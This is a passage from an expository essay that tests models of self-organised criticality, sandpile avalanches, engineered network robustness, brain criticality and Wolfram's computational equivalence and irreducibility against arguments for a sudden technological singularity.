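A theorem about a network model applies to a real network only as far as that network meets the theorem's assumptions, and it can be easy to miss when it doesn't. Most of the calculations above assume that links fall at random once the degrees are fixed, so that short loops are rare. *The structure and function of complex networks* states that the method fails for gamma below 7/3, because very large hubs create many short loops. Barabási's value of gamma for incoming links on the Web is 2.1, which is below that limit.

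The theorems also concern only connection. Artime and colleagues treat connection as the minimum a system needs to function. Joining a million AI agents into one cluster would allow a discovery to travel between them, but no theorem about giant components implies that the cluster would be more intelligent than its members. Researchers who use percolation as a model of learning likewise need experiments to link connection to ability.

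Models are more reliable when used to refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Two examples do this, though neither is a forecast. A scale-free network whose giant component grows from zero with an initial slope of zero refutes the claim that self-organised networks with hubs must change discontinuously, and Cho's tree refutes the claim that a single network always changes gradually.

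To make a forecast, someone has to measure the quantities in the equations. The superconducting layers behaved as predicted because heat couples their grains in the way the model requires. Fermi understood how neutrons behave in uranium and graphite, so he could correctly calculate that his pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013 that nobody understood how intelligence works well enough to make a similar calculation for AI.

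## Computer models of self-organisation: sandpiles, critical states and power laws

A random graph reaches its threshold only if something keeps adding links until the mean degree is 1. Physicists have also built models that move to a threshold on their own and stay there. These models are the source of the idea that a civilisation might permanently be in a state where a small disturbance could cause upheaval.

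### The sandpile

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) wanted to explain a kind of slow, irregular fluctuation found in electrical resistors, the flow of the Nile and the light of stars. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, they argued that many systems with interacting parts evolve naturally to a critical point, and illustrated this with a simulated pile of sand.

The pile is a square grid with some grains on each square. At each step one grain lands on a random square. A square that holds four or more grains topples, losing four grains and giving one to each of its four neighbours. A square at the edge has fewer neighbours, so some of its grains fall off the grid. If a neighbour now holds four or more grains, it topples too. The next grain lands only after all toppling has stopped. The table shows one avalanche on a three-by-three grid.

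| Event | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Grains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1 3 2 | 2 3 3 | 0 2 1 | 0 |
| A grain lands on the centre | 1 3 2 | 2 4 3 | 0 2 1 | 0 |
| The centre topples | 1 4 2 | 3 0 4 | 0 3 1 | 0 |
| The top middle square topples | 2 0 3 | 3 1 4 | 0 3 1 | 1 |
| The right middle square topples | 2 0 4 | 3 2 0 | 0 3 2 | 1 |
| The top right corner topples | 2 1 0 | 3 2 1 | 0 3 2 | 2 |

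One grain caused four topplings and 16 grain movements. If it had landed on any of the six squares with fewer than three grains, nothing would have toppled. A second grain on the centre would also cause no toppling, because the centre now holds only two.

Szczepaniak and Malarz (2026), in *Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld model for various topologies and ranges of interaction*, dropped 100 million grains on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares and counted how many grains moved in each avalanche. They also tried triangular and honeycomb grids, and rules under which grains travel further. In all six versions, avalanche sizes followed a power law, with exponents between 1.19 and 1.23. At an exponent of 1.2, avalanches of any given size are about 16 times as common as avalanches ten times larger. If sizes range from one movement to ten million and follow this law exactly, about 2 per cent of avalanches exceed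 a million movements, but they account for 84 per cent of all movement.

The exponent is less certain than the wide range of avalanche sizes. Lübeck and Usadel, in *Numerical Determination of the Avalanche Exponents of the Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld Model*, simulated grids up to 4,096 squares wide because the measured value depends on grid size. In *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite*, Bou-Rabee (2026) reviews numerical evidence that no single exponent describes the number of topplings.

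### Why nobody has to tune the pile

Let *k* be the average number of further topplings that one toppling triggers, as in a nuclear chain reaction. On a nearly empty grid, *k* is far below 1 and avalanches die out before they reach the edge, so sand accumulates and *k* rises. On an overfull grid, *k* is above 1 and avalanches sweep sand off the edge until *k* falls again. The pile settles with *k* close to 1, when one grain leaves, on average, for each grain that arrives. It reaches this point by losing sand, whereas Fermi's team had to pull out a rod to bring their reactor there. The pile needs time to fill first. With only 100,000 grains on a million squares, Szczepaniak and Malarz found no power law, because the squares that held three grains were too far apart to set one another off.

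The balance also makes huge avalanches unavoidable. Sand can leave only at the edge, so the average grain has to travel there. Deepak Dhar proved in 1990 that the average number of topplings can be calculated from a random walk, in which a particle takes steps in random directions until it leaves the grid. On a square grid *L* squares wide, the walk takes about 0.14*L*² steps on average, so when *L* is 1,000, each new grain causes an average of 140,000 movements. Since most grains cause few or none, a small number of avalanches must be enormous.

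### Evolution in bursts

In 1993 Bak and Kim Sneppen applied the same idea to evolution. Their model places species on a ring and gives each a random "fitness" between 0 and 1. At every step the least fit species goes extinct and a new species with a random fitness replaces it. The two neighbouring species also get new random fitnesses, because they had adapted to the species that disappeared. Suppose three neighbouring species have fitnesses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, and 0.2 is the lowest on the ring. The new numbers might be 0.5, 0.95 and 0.1. The third species' fitness fell from 0.9 to 0.1 only because it was next to the least fit species, and it will probably be the next to go extinct.

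After many steps, nearly all fitnesses lie above a threshold of about 0.667. A new fitness below the threshold starts an avalanche of replacements, which ends when every fitness is above the threshold again. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives an exponent of about 1.1 for the avalanche sizes. *A model of mass extinction* notes that the model reaches this state from any starting point.

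Palaeontologists use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for a fossil record in which species barely change for long periods and then change in bursts. *Local equilibrium in the Bak-Sneppen model* (2017) treats the model's avalanches as the punctuations. Writers on the singularity have adopted the term, and the model appears to give them the example they need of a burst of change without an outside cause such as an asteroid.

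Two features of the model limit its use for that purpose. First, its steps do not correspond to equal periods of time. The wait before a replacement depends on the fitness of the weakest species, so the modellers assumed the speed of the bursts and did not derive it. Second, *Self-Organization of Complex Systems* points out that evolution in this model progresses because the weakest species disappear, and strong species do not spread. Good's intelligence explosion instead depends on the most capable machine building a more capable one.

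### The argument for a sudden singularity

Supporters of sudden change can argue that economies and fields of research slowly build up strain, as the pile builds up sand, through unused discoveries, spare computing power and outdated institutions. If they have settled into a critical state, one new algorithm might set off a transformation of any size, and studying the algorithm would not reveal how large it would be. Willinger, Alderson and colleagues describe this as the traditional view in statistical physics, in which the details of how an event starts have almost no influence on how big it becomes. The usual sign of an approaching threshold would also be missing, because the system would always be at its threshold and so would always look the same. Szczepaniak and Malarz list the Wall Street crash of 1929 and the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period as examples of such events.

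The claim about surprise is reasonable, although it depends on what observers know. Anyone who can see the height of every square can work out the next avalanche exactly, as in the table above, but nobody has comparably detailed data on an economy.

The claim about speed is weaker. Under the rules of the sandpile model, no grain lands until the previous avalanche has ended, so an avalanche takes no time compared with the loading of the pile. A real avalanche of adoption, in which each firm that installs a technology pushes others to install it, might take longer than the build-up before it.

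The models give the least support to runaway growth. Every avalanche on a finite grid ends, because sand that reaches the edge is lost. Bou-Rabee proved in October 2026 that avalanches also end on an infinite flat grid, which has no edge, even though the average distance they reach is infinite. Physicists predict that the chance of an avalanche reaching beyond a distance *M* falls as 1/√*M*, so going four times as far is half as likely. At that rate, the chance shrinks to zero, but too slowly for the average to be finite.

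After a large avalanche, new grains replace the lost sand, and avalanches of each size remain as frequent as before. An intelligence explosion requires *k* to rise above 1 and stay there, but the sandpile's loss of sand keeps pushing *k* back towards 1.

A defender of the analogy could fairly reply that the models record only numbers of grains or levels of fitness, so they could not show a qualitatively new state even if one arose. The extinction of the dinosaurs let mammals take over many of their roles, but in the Bak–Sneppen model this change would appear only as a new set of random numbers. The models therefore do not rule out a lasting transformation, but they give no reason to expect one.

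### Power laws by design

Power laws can have causes other than criticality, though people are tempted to infer criticality when they find them in real data. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described one such cause in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They simulated a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one square. If that square holds a tree, the fire burns every tree in the connected cluster. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards.

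In a forest planted at random, the yield is highest near the density at which a giant component forms, when trees fill about 59 per cent of the squares. Above that density, one spark can destroy most of the forest. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do better by leaving lines of squares empty as firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. Carlson and Doyle also wrote a program that planted trees one at a time, each where it would add most to the expected yield. The yield kept rising as the density passed the critical value, and it exceeded 90 per cent. The sizes of the fires still followed a power law.

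A short calculation, similar to the simplified version in *Re-inventing Willis*, shows why. Suppose *p* sparks land per unit of area, and firebreaks divide the land into squares of side *l*. Each spark burns an area of *l*², so fires destroy *pl*² per unit of area. Each unit of area also needs a length 2/*l* of firebreak, at a cost *c* per unit of length. The total, *pl*² + 2*c*/*l*, is smallest when *l*³ = *c*/*p*. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best squares are ten times as wide and the fires 100 times as large. Suppose also that the density of sparks falls exponentially with distance from a road. The share of sparks landing beyond a given distance is then proportional to *p* at that distance. The exponential distribution of sparks therefore produces a power law for fires, in which the share of fires larger than *A* is proportional to *A* to the power −3/2.

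*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle's general theory produces a power law only by assuming three others. This is a reasonable objection to the theory as a universal explanation, but it is weaker for the forest, where the *l*² and the 1/*l* follow from geometry and Carlson and Doyle found power-law tails for several kinds of spark distribution. Another difficulty is that nobody designs a whole economy. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) addresses this by modelling systems as many self-interested players who each make decisions about their own part.

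The difference between the two explanations matters for forecasting catastrophes. In a sandpile, any grain may start an avalanche of any size, and small changes to the pile do not change the statistics of its avalanches. A designed system is robust against the hazards its designers planned for and extremely sensitive to others. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks land evenly across a forest designed for uneven sparks, large fires become more common than small ones. Carlson and Doyle give the crash of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the damage a software fault can do.

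Designers can also choose to have fewer disasters. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves the forest model for a risk-averse forester and finds that the power law no longer holds and disastrous fires become much rarer. Highly optimised tolerance offers good support for the idea that efficient, tightly connected societies can fail suddenly, but it contains no mechanism for a sudden gain in ability.

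### The Internet as a test case

The Internet is a good case for comparing these explanations because engineers know how they built it. Around 2000, several physicists attributed its bursts of traffic to self-organised criticality and its wiring to preferential attachment, the tendency of new nodes to link to well-connected ones. Walter Willinger and colleagues objected in 2002 that such models were merely "evocative", meaning that they reproduced a pattern without capturing its cause.

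The best-known claim was that an attacker could split the Internet into fragments by removing a few central routers, the machines that pass data between its parts. The reasoning was that if router connections follow a power law, a few hubs must hold the network together. This became famous as the Internet's "Achilles' heel". Alderson, Doyle and Willinger tried to refute the claim in a 2004 paper, which they looked back on in 2019 in *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*.

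The central example was a set of five networks with the same number of nodes and links and the same list of degrees, but very different structures. The hubs are in the middle of a network grown by preferential attachment, but in others they are at the periphery, where losing one cuts off only nearby users. The usual calculation of how attacks on hubs destroy a scale-free network assumes random wiring, so it does not apply to a network that engineers wired deliberately.

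Engineers have a strong reason to keep hubs out of the middle of a network, where they would be bottlenecks. A router can handle only so much data per second. One with a capacity of 1,000 gigabits per second can serve ten links of 100 gigabits or 1,000 links of one gigabit, but not 1,000 links of 100 gigabits. Alderson and colleagues calculated that scale-free designs carried about a hundredth as much traffic as their own design, which gathers many slow connections at the edge and sends their traffic through a sparse, fast core. Service providers in the early 2000s built their networks in much the same way.

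The dangerous weaknesses are in the rules that all the machines share. An accident or attack affecting the protocol that networks use to exchange routing information can make major websites unreachable while every hub keeps running. Carlson and Doyle's theory leads us to expect this kind of fragility.

Alderson and colleagues report that Internet researchers essentially abandoned scale-free models of the physical network, but that their attempts to persuade physicists were "mostly futile". By 2019 the original Achilles' heel publications had more than 10,000 citations between them. The three have spent years on one side of the dispute, but their case rests on router capacity and the layout of working networks, which are easier to check than an account of how the network grew. Their case holds whether or not node degrees follow a power law. Anyone who argues that a change at an Internet hub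 would quickly reach everything has to show where that hub is and what passes through it.

### The critical brain

Self-organised criticality has also become a theory of the brain, which would make it relevant to intelligence. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of electrical activity in cultured slices of rat cortex. The sizes of the bursts followed a power law with an exponent of 3/2. Activity in one region led, on average, to activity in one other, as in a chain reaction with *k* equal to 1.

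Reviewers disagree about whether the brain tunes itself to criticality. In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Hengen and Shew analysed 143 datasets published between 2003 and 2024. They concluded that healthy brains do, and blamed much of the controversy on a single choice of method. In *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) reply that non-critical systems also produce power laws, and that the exponents vary with how researchers group signals into bursts. They favour a rival theory in which neurons draw on energy supplies that recover slowly. In simulations based on this theory, power laws appeared over a more than threefold range of recovery times, whereas a critical point would occupy a narrow band. They propose using a drug to slow the energy supply of living neurons and checking whether the power law persists.

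Measurements of the human brain fall between these positions. *Robust Scaling in Human Brain Dynamics Despite Latent Variables and Limited Sampling* (2025) finds the resting brain slightly below the critical point, and also proves that unconnected signals can look critical when researchers sample only some of them. The evidence is good for activity on many scales but only suggestive for an actual critical point. In November 2026, Erdi and Ribeiro's *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* still called the idea "continuously debated".

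Settling whether the brain operates in a critical state would do little to support the argument for sudden change, because a critical brain works in that state every day. WashU's *A unified theory of the mind* quotes Hengen as saying that criticality is "the optimal computational state of the brain". If so, a machine that reached criticality would be catching up with brains, and would need some other advantage to surpass them.

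### Superintelligence as a critical phase

Byung Gyu Chae, of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks there is a further critical state beyond the human one. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (Chae, 2026) argues that human thought differs from that of other primates in organisation as well as speed. On this view, superintelligence would be another reorganisation, brought about by a phase transition, which would give the singularity a physical mechanism.

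The model represents the state of a mind as *N* numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in *N*-dimensional space. Two influences move the point. One pulls it towards a fixed distance *r* from the centre. Chae writes this pull as the slope of the potential (κ/4)(|*x*|² − *r*²)², where |*x*| is the point's current distance from the centre and κ sets the strength of the pull. This κ is unrelated to the degrees of a network. The other influence rotates the point around the centre without changing its distance from it. The point soon reaches the surface of a sphere of radius *r* and keeps circling there.

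Chae numerically computes relaxation rates, which measure how quickly a small displacement in each direction dies away. Displacements away from the sphere disappear fast, while those along its surface hardly fade. The number of directions with a rate below 0.02 grew roughly in proportion to *N*, and their share of all directions exceeded 99 per cent. The density of rates near zero followed a power law with an exponent between 0.6 and 1.0, which Chae takes as a sign of self-organised criticality.

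Chae brings in intelligence only by defining a system as superintelligent if a fixed share of its directions stays slow as *N* grows while the distance from the centre remains stable. The simulated system never has a problem to solve, so the analysis cannot show that slow directions make a system more intelligent.

The slow directions also follow almost entirely from the choice of a sphere. The pull depends only on distance from the centre, so in 1,000 dimensions nothing resists movement in the 999 directions along the surface. A marble in a perfectly circular groove can move around the circle just as freely, and a version of it with enough dimensions would meet the criterion. Chae reports that the slow directions vanish when the rotation is switched off, which seems inconsistent with the model's equations. Without rotation, the point comes to rest on the sphere, where the pull along the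 surface is still zero.

The link to sandpiles is also loose. Chae gives 2 as the standard exponent for relaxation times in self-organised critical systems, but the measured values imply an exponent between 2.6 and 3.0, and the simulations include no avalanches. Chae describes a growing system crossing a critical threshold, but in the simulations the number of slow directions rises steadily with *N* rather than jumping. Chae also holds that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do not generally enter the superintelligent phase, so making them larger would not test the theory. A better test would be to measure relaxation rates in a range of working AI systems and see whether those with more slow directions solve harder problems.

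## Computational equivalence: what is proved and what is conjectured

Chae's theory places a further level above human thought, but Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence implies that in one respect no further level exists, because some of the simplest systems are already at the highest one. Wolfram based this conjecture on experiments with very small programs. Its strongest support is a set of proofs about one of them, Rule 110.

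### Rule 110

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step all the cells update at once, and a cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight new values as a binary number. Rule 110 has the values 01101110, which is binary for 110.

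| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, puts the table into words: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same. Here are the first rows starting from a single 1, with zeros on either side of the part shown.

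| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

Between steps 2 and 3, for example, the middle of the three 1s becomes 0 because it has a 1 on each side, and the 0 just to the left of the group becomes 1 because it has a 1 on its right.

Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by how they behave over many steps. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns, and class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, which include Rule 110, produce small structures that travel across a regular background and interact when they meet. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call this classification heuristic and somewhat subjective.

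### What Cook, Neary and Woods proved

A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Any other system is universal if it too can simulate any Turing machine from a suitable starting state. Wolfram suspected by 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved it and published the proof in 2004.

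Cook invented a very simple kind of computer for the purpose, called the cyclic tag system. It has a main string of 0s and 1s and a list of other strings, which it cycles through in order. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the main string. If that symbol was 1, it also adds the current item on the list to the end. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives the example of the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11. The first step deletes a 1 and adds 101, which gives 1101. The second adds 110, giving 101110, and the third adds 10, giving 0111010. The string now begins with 0, so the fourth step only deletes that 0.

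Cook translated an arbitrary Turing machine into a cyclic tag system, and then into a starting row for Rule 110. The centre of the row holds the main string. A repeating pattern to its right holds the list, and one to its left sends in travelling structures that fix newly added symbols in place. Collisions delete and add symbols. Since an automaton never stops, Cook represented halting with the sequence 01101001101000, which the starting row eventually produces if and only if the Turing machine halts.

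The repeating patterns extend infinitely far in both directions, whereas an ordinary Turing machine starts with blank tape on both sides of its input. Computer scientists call universality on such a background "weak", a term that *Small Weakly Universal Turing Machines* applies to the tiny machines that simulate Rule 110. The background only repeats a finite block, and the whole starting row can be written out with Cook's 2009 recipe in a time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, which suggests that the background isn't doing the computing.

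A more serious limitation of Cook's original proof was speed. It used a method from 1964 in which the machine cannot detect which symbols are next to each other, so it has to write numbers as tally marks. A number with 20 binary digits can then need a million marks, and the simulation becomes exponentially slower than the original machine. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed how to simulate Turing machines with only a polynomial slowdown. The number of Rule 110 steps needed to simulate *t* steps of the Turing machine is then at most some fixed power of *t*. If the power were 4, a calculation of 100 steps would take 100 million steps, compared with about 10³⁰ if the slowdown were 2 to the power *t*.

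Their result also implies that predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. If many processors working together could predict it drastically faster, they could drastically speed up all those problems too, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

### The principle and its ceiling

Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), states the principle for "almost all processes that are not obviously simple". These, he writes, "can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". He calls it a bold hypothesis. It combines three claims:

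- a *ceiling*: no process, natural or artificial, can carry out a more sophisticated computation than a universal computer can
- a *low threshold*: very simple systems reach the ceiling, without anyone designing them to
- an *empty middle*: almost nothing lies between the obviously simple systems and the ceiling

The proposed upper limit on computation is close to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Wolfram extends this to physics. If a universal system could emulate the fundamental laws of nature, as he expects, then nothing in the universe, including brains, could compute more than that system. Nobody has yet found laws that settle whether such emulation is possible, so the extension remains conditional. Joosten (2018), in *On the necessity of complexity*, notes that a single procedure beyond the reach of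 Turing machines would refute the thesis. Most scientists still accept the thesis, even after the development of new kinds of computing such as DNA and quantum computing.

The ceiling concerns what a system can compute with unlimited time and memory, not how fast it computes. Quantum computers may solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer can eventually calculate everything they can. Two systems at the ceiling may therefore differ a billionfold in what they achieve in a day. Wolfram concludes that humans are computationally no more sophisticated than many simple programs. Some writers use this conclusion to argue against superintelligence.

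### The low threshold

Known examples support the idea that the threshold for universality is low. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) lists ever simpler universal automata, from Codd's in 1968 to Cook's. In 1989, Kristian Lindgren and Mats Nordahl used seven possible values per cell for an automaton in which each cell's next value depends only on itself and its nearest neighbours, whereas Rule 110 uses two.

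Proving the principle would take a theorem that covers nearly every rule that looks complicated, and no such theorem exists. When Israeli and Goldenfeld surveyed the elementary rules in 2006, the only ones they knew had been proved universal were Rule 110 and the three equivalent rules made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Wolfram argues that simple rules tend to have the same features as rules chosen at random, and that "presumably" almost all those with complicated behaviour are universal. He concedes that even this would not establish the full principle. Universality concerns what a system can do from a carefully prepared start, so a universal system may still do something simple from a different start. The principle covers almost any behaviour that looks complicated, including the rows that Rule 110 grows from a single 1, and nobody has shown that those rows amount to a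 sophisticated computation.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2002) made a related objection in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*. He granted that the principle goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, because Wolfram claims that universality is common in nature and can arise without being engineered, but still considered it "an expression of the conventional wisdom in theoretical computer science". He argued that tiny universal machines need their input in an extremely complicated code. Someone looking for a very short program to multiply matrices, for example, would only replace an impossible search among programs with an impossible search among codes.

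Aaronson also pointed out that the known simulations of Turing machines by tag systems were exponentially slow. Neary and Woods removed that difficulty four years later. Cook's recipe also weakens the complaint about codes, since a program can now produce the code mechanically. It does not remove the complaint, because Rule 110 is so small that the starting row has to contain all the other instructions, which makes a useful program very long.

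Another argument in the review shows that universality implies little about typical cases. Suppose we pick a row of *n* cells at random and ask whether Rule 110 could have reached it in *t* steps from a row with some special property. There are 2 to the power *n* possible rows, and each leads to exactly one row *t* steps later, so a row has one ancestor on average. A program can therefore quickly trace and check all the ancestors of most rows, though rare hard cases may still exist.

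### The empty middle

The claim that the middle is empty is the most original one, and it conflicts with a theorem. A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case of it. The standard example is the halting problem, determining whether a given program ever stops. In 1944 the logician Emil Post asked whether some undecidable problem is so much weaker than the halting problem that a machine given the answers to it still could not solve the halting problem. He considered only problems for which a program can list all the cases where the answer is yes. Finding such a problem took twelve years, as Joosten (2012) recounts in *Complexity fits the fittest*. Logicians call such levels of difficulty intermediate degrees of unsolvability.

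Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed two sets of numbers, *A* and *B*, such that no program can work out either set from answers about the other. Their method makes each possible program fail in turn. For a program that tries to work out *B* from *A*, they choose a number outside *B* and wait for the program to output that it is outside. If the program never does, it has failed. If it does, they add the number to *B* and freeze the part of *A* that the program used. A later step may need to change the frozen part, so they rank the programs. They can undo a freeze for the sake of a higher-ranked program, but must then start again on the lower-ranked one. They restart only a finite number of times for each program, so every program eventually fails.

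Neither set is decidable, because a program could compute a decidable set without any help from the other. Neither is as hard as the halting problem, because answers to the halting problem would be enough to compute both sets. Cellular automata span the full range of these degrees, so some have long-run behaviour of intermediate difficulty. Klaus Sutner raised the issue at Wolfram's own conference in his 2004 talk *CA and Intermediate Degrees*.

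Defenders such as Joosten answer that the processes that generate such examples are "very artificial" and unlikely to occur in nature. This defence of a claim about "almost all" processes is fair but partial, because nobody has specified how to count processes or what makes one natural. Joosten's better answer is that the construction looks intermediate only to someone who sees its output, while other aspects of the same process are universal. Sutner's *Computational processes, observers and Turing incompleteness* (2011) formally defines Wolfram's notion of a process and shows that the standard method for constructing intermediate degrees cannot establish that an intermediate process exists, but it leaves open whether another method can.

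The phrase "obviously simple" is also vague. Sutner (1989) reports a proof by Karel Culik and Sheng Yu that no program can sort every automaton into formal versions of Wolfram's classes. Without an agreed test, a defender can always reclassify an awkward example as simple. Joosten avoids some of this vagueness by applying the claim only to undecidable problems. But some decidable problems provably need exponential time, while others need only polynomial time. If all of them count as "obviously simple", intermediate cases are ruled out largely by definition.

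Joosten is sympathetic to the principle and suggests why it might be true. His version explicitly includes an upper limit, referring to "equivalent and maximal sophistication". He proposes that processes compete for space, matter and time, and that one able to simulate its neighbours can exploit them, much as a monkey that understands ants can fish them out of a nest with a stick. Sophisticated processes would then tend to survive. Simple ones would remain where energy runs short, or where many random events average out. He calls this argument heuristic and suggests testing it by running universal automata next to repetitive ones.

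He also suggests that human minds may have evolved to deal only with very simple and universal processes, and might overlook anything in between. He notes that almost all the important theorems that logicians have compared fall into one of five groups of equal logical strength. If we do overlook intermediate processes, that could explain why there seem to be none, but it would also make our failure to find them weak evidence that they do not exist.

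### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's principle leads to the claim that if a system and the person trying to predict it are equally sophisticated, the person may have no way to find its future state before the system reaches it. The process is then computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find its state after *n* steps is to go through every step.

Rule 158 has a shortcut. Starting from a single 1, it produces 111, then 11101, then 1110011, then 111011101. After any even number of steps *n*, the row consists of *n*/2 copies of 1110 followed by a 1. Reaching row one million step by step takes about a trillion cell updates, but the formula gives its two million digits directly. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for Rule 30 or Rule 110.

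Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, set out to define computational irreducibility exactly. They noticed that Wolfram's wording is too strict, because a program could go through slightly altered versions of all the states and correct only the last one. It would then avoid the true intermediate states without saving any work. Their definition therefore allows for near copies of the states.

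Let *f*(*n*) be the state after *n* steps, and *T*(*n*) the time that the most efficient step-by-step program needs to produce *f*(1), *f*(2), …, *f*(*n*). Another program follows approximately the same path if it writes down data *r*(1), *r*(2), … in order, and one fixed procedure can turn each *r*(*i*) into *f*(*i*) in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*i*)/*i*, the average time per step, as *i* grows. The process is computationally irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* follows approximately the same path.

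Zwirn and Delahaye proved that no program can then be faster than the step-by-step one by more than a constant factor. Converting each *r*(*i*) as it appears turns any program that computes *f*(*n*) into a step-by-step program, and the *n* conversions take negligible time compared with *T*(*n*). A step-by-step program cannot take much less time than *T*(*n*), so neither can the original program.

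The definition is clear, but Zwirn and Delahaye do not prove that any explicit process meets it. They list only candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, the *n*th prime number and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The powers of 2 look like a poor candidate, because repeated squaring reaches a high power while skipping most of the lower ones. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, makes the same observation about powers of 3.

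A weaker result holds for universal systems. Zwirn and Delahaye use a classical theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a modest factor across all its inputs. Since Rule 110 simulates such a machine with only polynomial slowdown, no method can predict it exponentially faster for every starting row. Smaller speedups remain possible, as do large ones for particular rows, such as the one with a single 1.

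Irreducibility differs from chaos, which magnifies small errors in the starting data, as in Hamacher's market model. A standard example of chaos is the rule that replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Errors roughly double at each step, so an error of one part in a billion spoils the forecast after about 30 steps. Yet if *x* starts as sin²(θ), it is sin²(2ⁿθ) after *n* steps, so anyone with exact data could calculate the answer without working through the steps in between. With Rule 110, by contrast, the starting row is known exactly, and the difficulty lies in computing the rows that follow.

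Irreducibility makes an answer slow to obtain, but a question is undecidable only if no general method is certain to answer it. Anyone can find the millionth row of Rule 110 by running the rule for a million steps, so finding it is a decidable problem even if the process is irreducible. However, no program can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will *ever* appear, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

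### Predicting the large scale

Forecasters rarely need the exact state of every part of a system. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether giving up detail could make complicated automata predictable. They tried to simplify all 256 elementary rules by coarse-graining, which means replacing each block of *N* cells with a single symbol.

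A coarse-graining succeeds only if two procedures give exactly the same result for every starting row. One runs the original rule for *N* steps and then summarises the blocks. The other summarises the blocks of the starting row and then runs a new rule for one step.

Rule 146, which looks random, passes this test with blocks of three cells. The summary is 1 if all three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The new rule is Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. Suppose the starting row has five neighbouring blocks full of 1s, with zeros around them. Rule 128 predicts that three full blocks will remain after three steps of Rule 146, one after six and none after nine. Replacing one partly or wholly empty block with another can alter the detailed pattern without limit, but it does not change this forecast.

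Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. The coarse version replaces each block of two cells with one of three symbols, for no cars, one car or two cars, and still follows the traffic jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and negatives. These failures may only reflect limited computing power, because the number of possible summaries grows extremely fast with block size, from about 65,000 for blocks of four two-symbol cells to about 3 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons summaries early when they cannot work. Searching blocks of up to seven cells, they found 56 further links between elementary rules, all with blocks of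 five or six.

The figure of 240 overstates how much became predictable. Many of the rules were simple to begin with, and some of the coarse versions discard very little. Rule 110 is the most important case because it is universal, but its coarse-graining to a simple rule relies on the sequence 01010, which can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. Marking that sequence as 1 and all other blocks of five as 0 gives a row that turns entirely to zeros. This forecast is correct but almost useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

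Israeli and Goldenfeld later found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 possible values per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Culik. The design left some entries in the rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that a cell keeps its value, a coarse version with four symbols correctly tracked three kinds of lasting structure and left out everything else. A universal system can therefore have large-scale features that are easy to predict, at least when the open entries in its rule table are filled favourably.

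Irreducibility applies to the full state of a system, but a forecast may need only a summary of that state. Krakauer and colleagues also require such a summary for emergence. Someone who argues that nobody could foresee a singularity because civilisation is computationally irreducible would have to show that the features people care about have no usable summary. A forecaster would need to find one, and the experiments provide no general method for doing so. Israeli and Goldenfeld found theirs by trial and error, testing different block sizes and summaries.

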